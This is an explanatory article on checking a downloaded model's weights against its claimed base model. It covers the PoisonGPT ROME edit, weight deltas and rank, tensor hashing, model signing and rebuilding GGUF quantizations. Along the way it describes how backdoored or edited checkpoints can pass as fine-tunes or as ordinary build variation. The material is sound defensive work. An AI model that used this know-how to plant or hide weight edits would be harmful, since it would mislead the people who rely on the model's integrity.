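# Checking a downloaded AI model's weights against its claimed base model

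## What a checkpoint claims and what can be compared

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download. Other people republish those weights after converting them to another file format, compressing them, blending them with a second model or training them further, and they often name the original model. An examiner can test such a claim by weight comparison, which means subtracting the original weights from the downloaded ones and checking whether the difference matches the changes the uploader described. A small malicious edit labelled as ordinary further training is hard to detect this way because ordinary training also changes the weights.

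### The PoisonGPT demonstration

In *PoisonGPT*, a July 2023 blog post for the company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin showed how little work such an edit takes. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published algorithm that makes a small change to one matrix so that the model completes a chosen sentence differently. They gave ROME a prompt template, a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and a new ending, Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, since ToxiGen has no questions about the moon.

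Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted what the model was. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people had downloaded it over 40 times by then. Mithril's fake page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the planted answer. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders very probably knew about the edit. A Hugging Face spokeswoman pointed out that Mithril's framing was also an advertisement (the company was selling a tool for certifying where a model comes from), but she conceded that even the best current ways of examining a model can miss important things about how it behaves. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, made PoisonGPT a case study. Mithril Security still lists a copy of the edited GPT-J on Hugging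 Face under its own name, and Huynh and Hardouin's post directs readers there.

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the model's other facts stay the same, but there was already published evidence that ROME edits can affect them. Two months earlier, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, had run ROME on the same GPT-J-6B, with edits from a benchmark of false statements. After each edit, they asked about neighbouring subjects and counted how often the model still gave the true answer more probability than the planted one. The unedited model did so on 83% of prompts and the edited models on 79%, so the edits seemed to have little effect on neighbouring subjects. Then they put the edited fact in front of each question, for example a sentence giving the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English before a question about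 Montesquieu's. The unedited model's score fell to 63%, perhaps because models tend to favour words that have just appeared in the prompt, while the edited models' score fell to 33%.

*But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another flaw, based mostly on tests of the older and smaller GPT-2. A ROME edit works only when the prompt contains the words that name the subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still brings up the Colosseum when a prompt about Rome doesn't mention the tower, and it can still place the tower in Paris when the prompt is about Paris. The Gagarin model would therefore probably still describe Neil Armstrong correctly if the prompt didn't include the phrase about the first man on the moon.

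The edit leaves traces in the model's outputs, but a tester has to guess the edited subject to find them. Comparing weights doesn't require that guess. EleutherAI's own files were public, so anyone who subtracted one model's weights from the other's would have found a difference that should not have been there.

### Five claims, four questions

A checkpoint is one or more files that store a model as named arrays of numbers, called tensors. The suspect checkpoint is the downloaded one, and the claimed base is the original it supposedly comes from. The word "suspect" does not imply tampering.

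On Hugging Face, the claim usually sits in a metadata field. According to the site's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders enter the name of the base model, or several names for a merge. The site then infers whether the upload is an adapter, a merge, a quantized version or a fine-tune, unless the uploader specifies the relation. The documentation describes no comparison of weights to check these entries. Many uploaders skip the field. An undated count on librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* found base-model information for 38% of about 887,000 models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the same kind of metadata to reconstruct family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site, so its trees show declared relationships.

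Hugging Face's list of relations has no entry for an exact copy or a plain format conversion. Those claims are implicit in a file name or a line of description, as they were with PoisonGPT. An adapter is a way of storing a fine-tune, so it isn't a separate claim. That leaves five claims an examiner may have to test.

| Claim | What the uploader did, if it is true | What the examiner should find |
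|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Uploaded the same weights again | Every tensor identical, bit for bit |
| Format conversion | Moved the tensors to another file layout or number format | The same values, apart from predictable rounding |
| Quantized version | Rounded the weights to a small set of levels to save memory | The values that the stated rounding method gives for the base |
| Merge | Combined several models by arithmetic on their weights | The values that the stated recipe gives for the named parents |
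| Fine-tune | Trained the base further on new data | A difference of a kind that training could have made |

The fine-tune claim in the last row is the weakest, because training on different data, for longer or with other settings gives different weights, all of them legitimate. If someone claims a copy, a conversion, a quantization or a merge, an examiner with the base and the recipe can compute the expected weights and look for deviations. A tamperer who can choose the label therefore has good reason to call the checkpoint a fine-tune.

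An examiner works through four questions:

1. Are the bits the same?
2. If they differ, do the weights descend from the claimed base at all?
3. What changed, in which tensors, and by how much?
4. Does that change match the declared one?

PoisonGPT is an easy case. Its bits differ from EleutherAI's, its weights plainly descend from GPT-J, and the change is confined to one layer. Since the page declared no change, any change contradicts it. If Mithril had instead presented the same file as GPT-J fine-tuned for history lessons, the bits would be expected to differ and the descent would match the claim. A checker would then have to judge whether a change confined to one layer looks like the result of training on history lessons. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from cases like this.

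### Where the matrices sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their large tensors serve standard functions. GPT-J, for example, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 28 layers computes an update from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the result.

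Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions. Its query, key and value matrices read from the residual stream, and its output matrix writes back to it. The MLP is a small network that handles each position separately. One matrix, or two in many newer models, reads from the stream and produces a longer vector. A final matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the result and writes it back.

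Facts about named things seem to pass through the MLPs in particular. According to *But is it really in Rome*'s account of the research behind ROME, when the model processes the word "Tower", the MLPs in the early-middle layers add information about the Eiffel Tower, including its location, to the residual stream. The model uses this information later when it has to name the city. ROME changes a down-projection matrix in those layers, which in GPT-J has about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model.

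### Measuring a change: size and rank

The weight delta, ΔW, is a matrix of the suspect checkpoint minus the same matrix of the claimed base. A two-by-two example is enough to show what an examiner measures on it. Here W is the base and W′ the suspect:

```
W  =  4.00  -2.00     W' =  4.25  -1.75     ΔW =  0.25   0.25
      2.00   1.00           2.25   1.25           0.25   0.25
```

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For W it is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, and for ΔW it is √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5. The relative delta norm is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W, here 0.5 / 5 = 0.1.

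An examiner uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the shape of the change, which its size leaves out. The SVD splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces σ·u·vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 (the singular vectors) and σ is the strength of the piece (the singular value). The ΔW above has a single piece, with σ = 0.5 and both u and v equal to (0.71, 0.71). It changes the output for an input x by 0.5 × (v·x) × u, so the change always lies along u, and its size depends only on how far x extends along v. An input of (1, 1) shifts the output by (0.5, 0.5), while an input of (1, −1) causes no shift because it is at right angles to v. A rank-one change therefore suits someone who wants to alter one fact and disturb little else, and ROME's update has this form.

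Now flip the sign of the bottom-right entry of ΔW, from 0.25 to −0.25. The Frobenius norm is still 0.5 and the relative delta norm still 0.1. But the SVD now gives two pieces of equal strength, about 0.354 each, and no input escapes the change. The stable rank puts this contrast into one number:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² / (largest singular value)²

The stable rank is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 for the original ΔW and 0.25 / 0.125 = 2 for the version with the flipped sign. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it can range from 1 to 4,096. Ordinary rank, the number of non-zero singular values, is less useful on real files because rounding adds a small error to every entry, which makes nearly every delta full-rank. The stable rank barely changes as long as these errors are small compared with the main part of the delta.

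### Rounding in bfloat16

Developers distribute most large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighboring values is 1/128, or about 0.008, between 1 and 2, and about 0.00012 near 0.02, a common size for a weight.

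If training moves a weight that already sits on one of these values by less than half a step, the change disappears when the developer saves the file. A fine-tune can therefore leave a large share of weights exactly as they were. This share is called update sparsity, and a high value does not by itself mean that somebody edited a few weights by hand. Rounding can also create unintended differences. Saving a 32-bit model in bfloat16 shifts a typical weight by up to 0.4% of its value. Before interpreting a small ΔW, an examiner has to know the noise floor, which is the size of difference that rounding or hardware produces on its own.

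### LoRA, backdoors and triggers

Many fine-tunes are low-rank by design. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product, up to a scaling factor, is the change, so W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The uploader can publish B and A separately as an adapter, or add their product to the base and publish a merged model. (This kind of merge involves one base, unlike the merge of several models in the table.) A practical guide, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), recommends publishing the adapter by default for a beginner's exercise and documenting the exact base model and revision with it. Examiners should also prefer an adapter, because they can get ΔW from it without subtracting the base. With a merged model they have to do the subtraction,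 and the result has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding error. A low-rank change is therefore not proof of wrongdoing, since an honest LoRA fine-tune produces one in every matrix the trainer chose to adapt.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a rare phrase or something more diffuse, such as a writing style. One set of experiments in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* used prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang. PoisonGPT also gives its false answer only in response to certain words, but any pupil asking about the moon might type them. Someone who plants a backdoor normally picks a trigger that testers will not find by chance, so the weights are worth examining even when every test prompt gets a normal response.

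### What the examiner has to work with

The examiner is usually assumed to have the full weights of the suspect checkpoint and the claimed base, good reason to trust that copy of the base, and no access to the training data. In practice, examiners often have less than this.

If the suspect's weights are unavailable, for instance because a company offers the model only through an online service, the examiner cannot compare tensors or compute ΔW. The examiner can send prompts to both models and compare the answers, but must again guess the subject or the trigger. If the base's weights are unavailable because its developer withdrew them or the uploader never named the base, the examiner can still test the suspect against likely ancestors. If none of them fits, the examiner cannot determine what changed.

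A base that nobody can vouch for is riskier, because the comparison still runs and gives a result. If the suspect model and the supposed original contain the same edit, the comparison shows no difference. A familiar name doesn't guarantee the original files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how cloud catalogues and software fetch models from Hugging Face by name even after the original owner has deleted or transferred them. Whoever takes over the name can then supply other files. The metadata field for the base also gives a name without a revision, and a repository's contents can change between revisions.

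The base may also be someone's derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models two or more rounds of derivation from an original. Laufer and colleagues traced one family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, that had reached five generations and 147 models. Subtracting the immediate parent's weights shows only the changes made in the latest step. An edit made two generations back cancels out of ΔW, and the examiner needs trusted weights from an earlier ancestor to see it.

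Examiners lack the training data more often than anything else they need, and its absence matters most for fine-tunes. With the data and the training settings, an examiner could repeat the training and compare the results, although Huynh and Hardouin argued that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to arrive at the same weights. Without them, an examiner can judge whether a ΔW looks like the result of training in general, but not whether it matches what this particular training should have produced.

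## Comparing hashes of files and tensors

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and the same bytes always give the same code. The usual choice is SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a downloaded file and the publisher's original share one, an examiner can treat them as identical. Comparing hashes takes little work once the file is downloaded. Choosing what to compare with and interpreting a mismatch are harder.

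### Choosing the reference

The reference hash has to come from the original publisher. A hash on the suspect model's page can reveal a damaged download but not an edit, because an uploader who edits a model can publish the correct hash of the edited file. For PoisonGPT, an examiner would have needed the hash of EleutherAI's file, not the hash of the file uploaded under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name.

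That assumes the examiner knows who the original publisher is, but the base-model field on Hugging Face is often empty. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found usable base-model metadata in 25.8% of all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026. Even among the 20% with the most downloads, 54.3% had none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar overall share with metadata, 29.6% of 1,922,385 models. Some fields are legitimately empty, since a model trained from scratch has no base to declare.

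The model card, the free-text description on the page, may name the base when the field doesn't. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used a language model to read model cards and concluded that about 60% of some 800,000 models had no card or one without useful information about the model's origin. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. The others often named only the family's original model.

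Reading the card is still worthwhile. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that ranks the model names in a card's text by order of appearance. The program found the correct base for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models, nearly always as the first name.

Wrong entries are harder to count than missing ones. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows a model's true lineage. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only 6 of 80 randomly chosen LoRA adapters passed an audit against their declared base. The most common failure was a base mismatch, which affected 43% to 96% of the adapters that loaded, depending on the model family and size. These figures may overstate how often uploaders name the wrong base, because the researchers drew the adapters from text searches for a model's name, which can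 also return adapters made for a sibling model.

Researchers who build lineage tests often rely on the same field. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats an explicit base-model entry as the most reliable ground truth, so its accuracy figures partly measure agreement with what uploaders typed. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, avoided this by testing their tool on 15 models whose parentage the publishing organisations had documented elsewhere. An examiner can also look for such documentation.

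The examiner also needs the right revision of the base. Hugging Face gives each revision an identifier, and the examiner should record it and compare against that revision only. Recording these details takes little work. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a paper on an unrelated networking problem, lists in its appendix the repository, revision and download date for every model used. If the suspect's page names no revision, the examiner may have to try several before concluding that nothing matches.

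### Hashing the files, then the tensors

The examiner starts by hashing every file in both repositories. Exact copies are common enough that this may be the only check needed. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged.

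The small files need hashing too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares official models with community copies that another user had modified to remove refusals. A copy of Google's Gemma came with an older chat template, the file that sets how a conversation is formatted as text for the model. The template mangled some of the input, so the researchers discarded that run and repeated it with the official template. If they hadn't checked the template, they could have attributed its effects to the weights.

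When the weight files differ, the next step is to hash the tensors inside them. Most current models use the safetensors format, in which each file begins with a header that gives every tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The raw values follow. As Bin Adil and Aamir explain, a program can fetch the header alone, which takes up a few kilobytes, so an examiner can compare the two inventories before downloading about 15 GB for a seven-billion-parameter model. For each tensor, the examiner then records:

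(name, shape, number type, SHA-256 of the raw bytes)

The comparison needs all four entries: name, shape, type and hash. If someone swapped the matrices of two layers, the same hashes would all be present, but under the wrong names. The same bytes also give a different matrix if a program reads them with another shape, and different numbers if it reads them as another type. For example, the two bytes that stand for 1.0 in bfloat16 stand for 1.875 in float16, the older 16-bit format.

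The hash function should be cryptographic. Lan and colleagues use xxHash to find duplicate tensors, which is sensible for saving disk space, but xxHash is built for speed and does not protect against deliberately constructed collisions. Speed is rarely a problem for a single examination. Wang and colleagues' program processed tensors at 1,350 MB per second on a 48-core server, and at that rate a 15 GB model would take about 11 seconds.

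There is little reason to hash only a sample of the tensors. If an attacker changed one tensor out of 291, an examiner who hashed 30 at random would have about a 10% chance of including it. Liu and Tsai (2026) state in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the number of random checks needed to catch a change in m units out of N with a fixed probability grows in proportion to N/m, so smaller edits take more checks to find.

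If every tensor record matches, nobody has changed the weights from those in the reference. The model may still behave differently if its template, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or its configuration has changed. A match also doesn't show that the reference is safe, since a backdoor planted before publication would be in both copies.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

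A file hash covers the header and layout as well as the weights, so ordinary repackaging can change it. Other routine steps change the tensors themselves, often including two large matrices outside the layers: the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token.

| Cause | Effect on tensor hashes | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
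| Different sharding (splitting of a large model into several files) | None | Another number of files, or other file sizes |
| Header metadata | None | The files differ only in the header |
| Tensor order | None | Same names, at different positions in the file |
| Serialization format, for example PyTorch to safetensors | None, once a program has loaded both | Another file extension |
| Number type | Every converted tensor differs | The header gives another type |
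| Padded or extended vocabulary | Embedding and output matrix differ | These matrices have extra rows, and the original rows match when hashed alone |
| Tied or untied embeddings | One tensor is extra or missing | The extra output matrix has the same hash as the embedding |
| Rows reordered by a converter | Query and key matrices differ | The same rows appear in another order |

Differences in tensor order are common. Wang and colleagues report that many safetensors files list tensors alphabetically, whatever order the base model used. For one model, they compared whole-tensor hashing with a method that matches smaller chunks of a file. The results differed mainly in the embedding, where the chunk method still found matching parts. They think this is probably because fine-tuners add tokens to the vocabulary, which changes the tensor's hash but leaves most of its contents unchanged. Developers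 also pad the embedding with unused rows because some hardware runs faster when the number of rows is a multiple of a certain number.

Some models use a single matrix as both the embedding and the output matrix, and certain tools untie the two by saving the matrix twice. If the suspect model has one more tensor than the base, the examiner should compare the extra tensor's hash with the embedding's to check whether it is just a copy.

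A change of number type can look the most alarming because it can change every tensor's hash at once. Bin Adil and Aamir found a Llama 2 fine-tune in bfloat16 whose parent was in float16. An examiner can undo some of these conversions exactly. Every bfloat16 value can be represented exactly in 32 bits, so converting a 32-bit copy of a bfloat16 base back to bfloat16 should restore the original hashes. If the uploader instead converted a 32-bit base to bfloat16, the examiner has to apply the same rounding to the base before comparing hashes.

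Many programs for running models on personal computers use the GGUF format. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, converting a Llama-type model to GGUF reorders the rows of its query and key matrices, and reversing the reordering makes the converted model comparable to the original again.

An innocent explanation has to account for every tensor that differs. Padding can explain a longer embedding matrix but not a changed attention matrix in the tenth layer. Row reordering by a converter can't explain a change in that layer alone, because the converter reorders rows in every layer.

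### An example with one differing tensor

Suppose a page describes its model as an unmodified re-upload of a 32-layer base model. Each layer has nine tensors: four attention matrices, three MLP matrices and two short vectors for rescaling values. With the embedding, a final rescaling vector and the output matrix, this makes 291. The base comes in two files and the download in four, and no file hashes match. The headers of both models list the same tensor names, shapes and data types. When the examiner hashes the tensors, 290 match. The exception is the down-projection of layer 5, a bfloat16 matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 in both models.

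The suspect descends from the base, because separate training would not reproduce hundreds of matrices bit for bit. The different sharding explains why the file hashes differ, but none of the causes in the table explains a mismatch in a single down-projection whose shape and type are unchanged. Unless the comparison went wrong, the claim of an exact copy is false. The change is confined to about 59 million weights, under 1% of a seven-billion-parameter model. How large the change is remains unknown, because one flipped bit and a completely rewritten matrix both produce a mismatch.

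The examiner next rules out mistakes by downloading both files again, repeating the hashes, and checking whether another revision of the base contains the suspect's version of the tensor. Then they load the two matrices and count the entries that differ.

Tensors with different hashes can still hold the same numbers. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt published 8-bit versions of two small Qwen models on an ARM processor, 334 of 335 tensors matched in each. The remaining tensor contained blocks of zeros that the ARM processor had stored with different codes from those used by the processor that made the published version. The nearest equivalent in bfloat16 is a zero stored with a plus sign in one file and a minus sign in the other.

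If only a few values differ, the cause may be storage damage, although someone could also have flipped those bits on purpose. If millions differ, somebody almost certainly computed a new matrix. A ROME edit looks like this in a hash comparison, so the examiner would then measure the size and rank of ΔW and ask the uploader to explain the change.

If the same page had described the model as a fine-tune, the hashes would have been consistent with that description, because a trainer can freeze 290 tensors and update one, although this is unusual.

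### Signed models and hashes stored by hubs

Hubs also compute their own hashes. Wang and colleagues describe how Hugging Face compares content hashes to avoid storing the same file twice. Such a hash identifies the bytes the site received, whether the model is original or edited. An examiner can use it as a reference only if the file is in the original publisher's repository, and must then trust both the site and the security of the publisher's account.

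A signature removes some of that dependence. OpenSSF Model Signing is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. OpenSSF designed the format to cover configuration files, tokenizers and datasets along with the weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the supported hash functions.

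A publisher can sign with its own key or certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account at an identity provider. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows the commands for version 1.0 of the tool. To verify a model, the examiner has to enter the identity they expect and the provider that confirms it. The owner of the misspelled EleuterAI account could have produced a valid signature under that name, and the check would fail only if the examiner entered EleutherAI's real identity.

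Signatures also don't carry over to derived models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation requires new hashes and a new signature, and that even resharding breaks the old signature. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer. Liu and Tsai note that the quantizer can sign the quantized file, but the signature establishes only who published it. A dishonest quantizer could also produce a valid signature for a backdoored file.

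In 2025, Google announced a plan to build signing into the upload process of model hubs. Adoption has been partial. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog, but that verification at download is still a manual step. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the standard, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, and that signatures often don't cover templates and configuration files. It is unclear how many models on Hugging Face are signed, so an examiner should look for a signature but expect to compare hashes by hand.

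## Reproducing a declared conversion, quantization or merge

When the download's tensors differ from the base's but the uploader has declared a conversion, quantization or merge on the model page, the examiner can repeat that operation on a trusted copy of the base and compare the result with the download. Any remaining difference may come from an undeclared edit or from the examiner using a different tool version or setting than the uploader did, and much of the work is ruling out the second possibility.

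### Conversions between number formats

Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16 but 23 fraction bits instead of seven, while float16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Float16 is therefore more precise than bfloat16 over a smaller range: it stops at 65,504 and loses precision below about 0.00006. If the converter rounds every weight to the nearest available value, the examiner should find these differences:

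| Conversion | Largest honest difference per weight |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 or float16 to float32 | None |
| float32 or float16 to bfloat16 | 0.39% of the weight |
| float32 to float16 | 0.049% of the weight, or 0.00000003 for weights below about 0.00006 |
| bfloat16 to float16 | None for weights above about 0.000008, and 0.00000003 for smaller ones |

The examiner needs these bounds only if the tensor hashes still differ after converting the base. A converter that cuts off the extra bits instead of rounding can change a value by up to 0.78% in bfloat16, and the examiner can also try converting the base that way.

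A float32 file made from a bfloat16 base allows an even simpler check, because the last 16 bits of every number must be zero. If any of those bits are nonzero in a tensor, somebody has computed new values for it. The check for a conversion from bfloat16 to float16 is almost as strict, because few weights change. In a matrix whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about three weights in 10,000 are small enough to change.

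Converters also rename tensors, transpose matrices and fuse several matrices into one, for example by stacking the query, key and value matrices. These steps don't change the numbers themselves, so the examiner can undo them before comparing hashes, as with the reordered rows in GGUF files. A few converters also do arithmetic. The one in llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format, adds 1 to certain rescaling weights in Google's Gemma models. Running the converter the uploader used is therefore safer than imitating it.

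Liu and Tsai tried this on only one repository, which held a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran the named converter on the developer's checkpoint, using a different machine from the uploader's, and reproduced the published float16 file bit for bit. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors but different metadata.

### Scales, codes and half a step

Quantization rounds much more coarsely. A group of weights shares one number, the scale, and the file stores each weight as a small integer, the code. To run the model, a program multiplies each code by the scale and, in some formats, adds a shared minimum. Neighbouring codes represent values one scale apart, a gap called a step. Rounding to the nearest code therefore changes a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight lies outside the range the codes cover.

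Take a 4-bit format with codes from −8 to 7 and a group of four weights with a scale of 0.01:

```
base weight           0.0231   -0.0418    0.0149    0.0662
divided by scale      2.31     -4.18      1.49      6.62
expected code         2        -4         1         7
distributed code      3        -4         1         7
distributed weight    0.03     -0.04      0.01      0.07
difference            0.0069    0.0018    0.0049    0.0038
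```

The last three weights differ from the base by no more than half a step (0.005). The first base weight rounds to code 2, but the distributed file has 3, so that code is not a rounding of the base. The scale doesn't explain the mismatch, because the file stores one scale for the whole group and the other three codes agree with it.

A tamperer might instead edit the full-precision weights by small amounts and quantize the result honestly. Raising 0.0231 to 0.0245 has no effect after quantization, because both values round to code 2. Raising 0.0249 to 0.0251 is an edit seven times smaller, but it moves the code from 2 to 3 and the quantized weight by a full step of 0.01. When weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, shifting them all by d changes a fraction of the codes roughly equal to d divided by the step. In this example, a shift of 0.0001 would change about 1% of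 the codes, so a matrix of 59 million weights would contain about 590,000 codes that the base could not have produced.

An edit below half a step therefore either shows up as wrong codes or scales, or leaves them unchanged and has no effect on the quantized model. Different weights can round to the same codes, so the examiner has to check any full-precision file from the same uploader separately.

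Some planted edits may not survive rounding. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes rounding edited models to 8 and 4 bits. Three of the models produced exactly the planted output before rounding, but none of the 4-bit versions tested did. The researchers used a single scale for each tensor, which is much cruder than the formats people download, and they did not establish that the rounded models were still useful. They don't claim that quantization removes edits in general.

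### Reproducing a GGUF file

With the simplest quantizers, anyone who has the base model can recompute both the scale and the codes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) gives a few lines of code for one that divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Most GGUF files use a more complicated method called k-quants.

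Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) wrote out the k-quant algorithm in *Mind the Gap*. As far as they knew, it had previously existed only as source code. The algorithm groups weights into superblocks of 256. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, a superblock contains eight blocks of 32 weights, each with its own scale and minimum, which the algorithm also quantizes. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K* documentation, a superblock consists of two 16-bit numbers, 12 bytes of scales and minimums, and 128 bytes of codes. That makes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

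The program searches for each scale by starting from a simple guess and trying slight variations. For each variation, it assigns codes and refits the scale and minimum to those codes, then it keeps the version with the smallest error. The uploader can also supply an importance matrix, which contains statistics collected by running the model on sample text, so that the search gives more weight to errors that matter for the output. A tiny difference in the arithmetic can make the search choose a different scale, which then changes codes throughout the block.

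A correct rebuild often doesn't match because compilers differ in how they handle rounding. Many processors can compute a·b + c in one operation with a single rounding, and some compilers use this operation by default while others don't. Liu and Tsai quantized the same file on an ARM and an Intel-type machine with default settings. The outputs differed for three of the four formats they tried, all except Q8_0, an 8-bit format without a scale search. When they turned off the combined operation, all four matched.

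Uploaders rarely record such settings. Liu and Tsai checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a GGUF weight file. None recorded the full build environment, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release. But the full-precision weights and any importance matrix were apparently obtainable for 148 of them, so an examiner can often try to guess the missing settings.

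Liu and Tsai tested how well guessing works on eight files from four repositories whose cards were unusually complete. They reproduced one file using only what the cards disclosed. A label such as Q4_K_M names a standard mix of formats in which some tensors get more bits than others, but the cards didn't mention that the uploader had changed the mix. The header gives each tensor's format, so an examiner can copy the actual mix from there. With that mix and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on the Intel-type machine. The eighth came from an older llama.cpp release whose results also depend on the processor's instruction set, and none of the six configurations they tried matched it.

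The importance matrix is harder to replace. When one was recomputed from the same text with the same release, none of its 186 entries was bit-identical to the original, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. An examiner therefore needs the uploader's own matrix, without which an exact comparison will probably fail even for an honest file. A match obtained with that matrix shows that it was used to produce the file, but not that the uploader chose it in good faith.

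A wrong recipe can also lead to a false accusation. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, investigated files that gave useless answers to coding tasks. They came from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. An earlier version of the study compared them with another uploader's files and reported that the library's conversions were defective, but only the other uploader had used an importance matrix. When Patodiya rebuilt five of the failing files from the original checkpoints without an importance matrix, every tensor matched (434 in each of four Qwen files and 197 in a Phi-3.5 file). To match the Phi file, Patodiya had to set 32 fused query-key-value tensors to a 2-bit format instead of the 3-bit format that the current llama.cpp uses.

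The comparison script also wrongly reported every rebuild as different at first, because it hashed the tensors in the order they appeared in the file. Patodiya also found copies of the Phi file on Hugging Face under unrelated names, including one with the same tensors but a different file hash. An examiner who mistook that copy for an independent conversion would have been comparing the suspect file's tensors with a copy of the same tensors.

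Patodiya reproduced five files exactly, and none of them solved any of 164 programming problems. The 2-bit Qwen model solved 106 to 113 of the problems when it was quantized with an importance matrix. So an exact match shows that the uploader followed the recipe, but the recipe may be bad.

### When the rebuild doesn't match

An examiner who can't reproduce the scales can still test the codes. The last step of the algorithm, as Egashira and colleagues describe it, assigns each weight the nearest code under the final scale and minimum. The examiner can therefore use the scales in the distributed file to recompute the codes from the base. Differences in the scale search then don't affect the comparison, and a code that someone moved by a step should show up as a mismatch. Some formats need a small tolerance because the program computes the codes before it rounds the scale for storage.

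The examiner can judge the scales themselves by their rounding error. If a block's stored scale gives a much larger error than the scale from a rebuild, the quantizer's search probably didn't choose it, although an importance matrix can account for a somewhat larger error.

The recomputation doesn't work for every method. GPTQ, which is common for models that run on graphics cards, rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. A quantized weight can therefore be more than half a quantization step from the base weight, even in a genuine file. To reproduce a GPTQ file, the examiner needs the calibration text and the tool version, and may still not get an exact match.

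Comparing the distributed weights with an imperfect rebuild is less reliable. Liu and Tsai measured the differences that arise without tampering in a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M. The compiler setting alone changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of their tensor. Moving a quantized code by one step typically changed a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. An examiner can distinguish one-step changes from compiler differences by counting large differences, if there are enough of them. But when the examiner doesn't know the uploader's build environment, about two million randomly placed one-step changes can pass as normal build variation.

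A targeted edit needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts by moving codes single steps, which kept every change below the size their test counted. The test missed the edit, but recomputing the codes from the base should expose it. They conclude that verification should rest on exact reproduction, and recommend that llama.cpp switch off the arithmetic shortcut by default. In their test, switching it off made no measurable difference to the quantized model's quality.

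### Models that misbehave only after quantization

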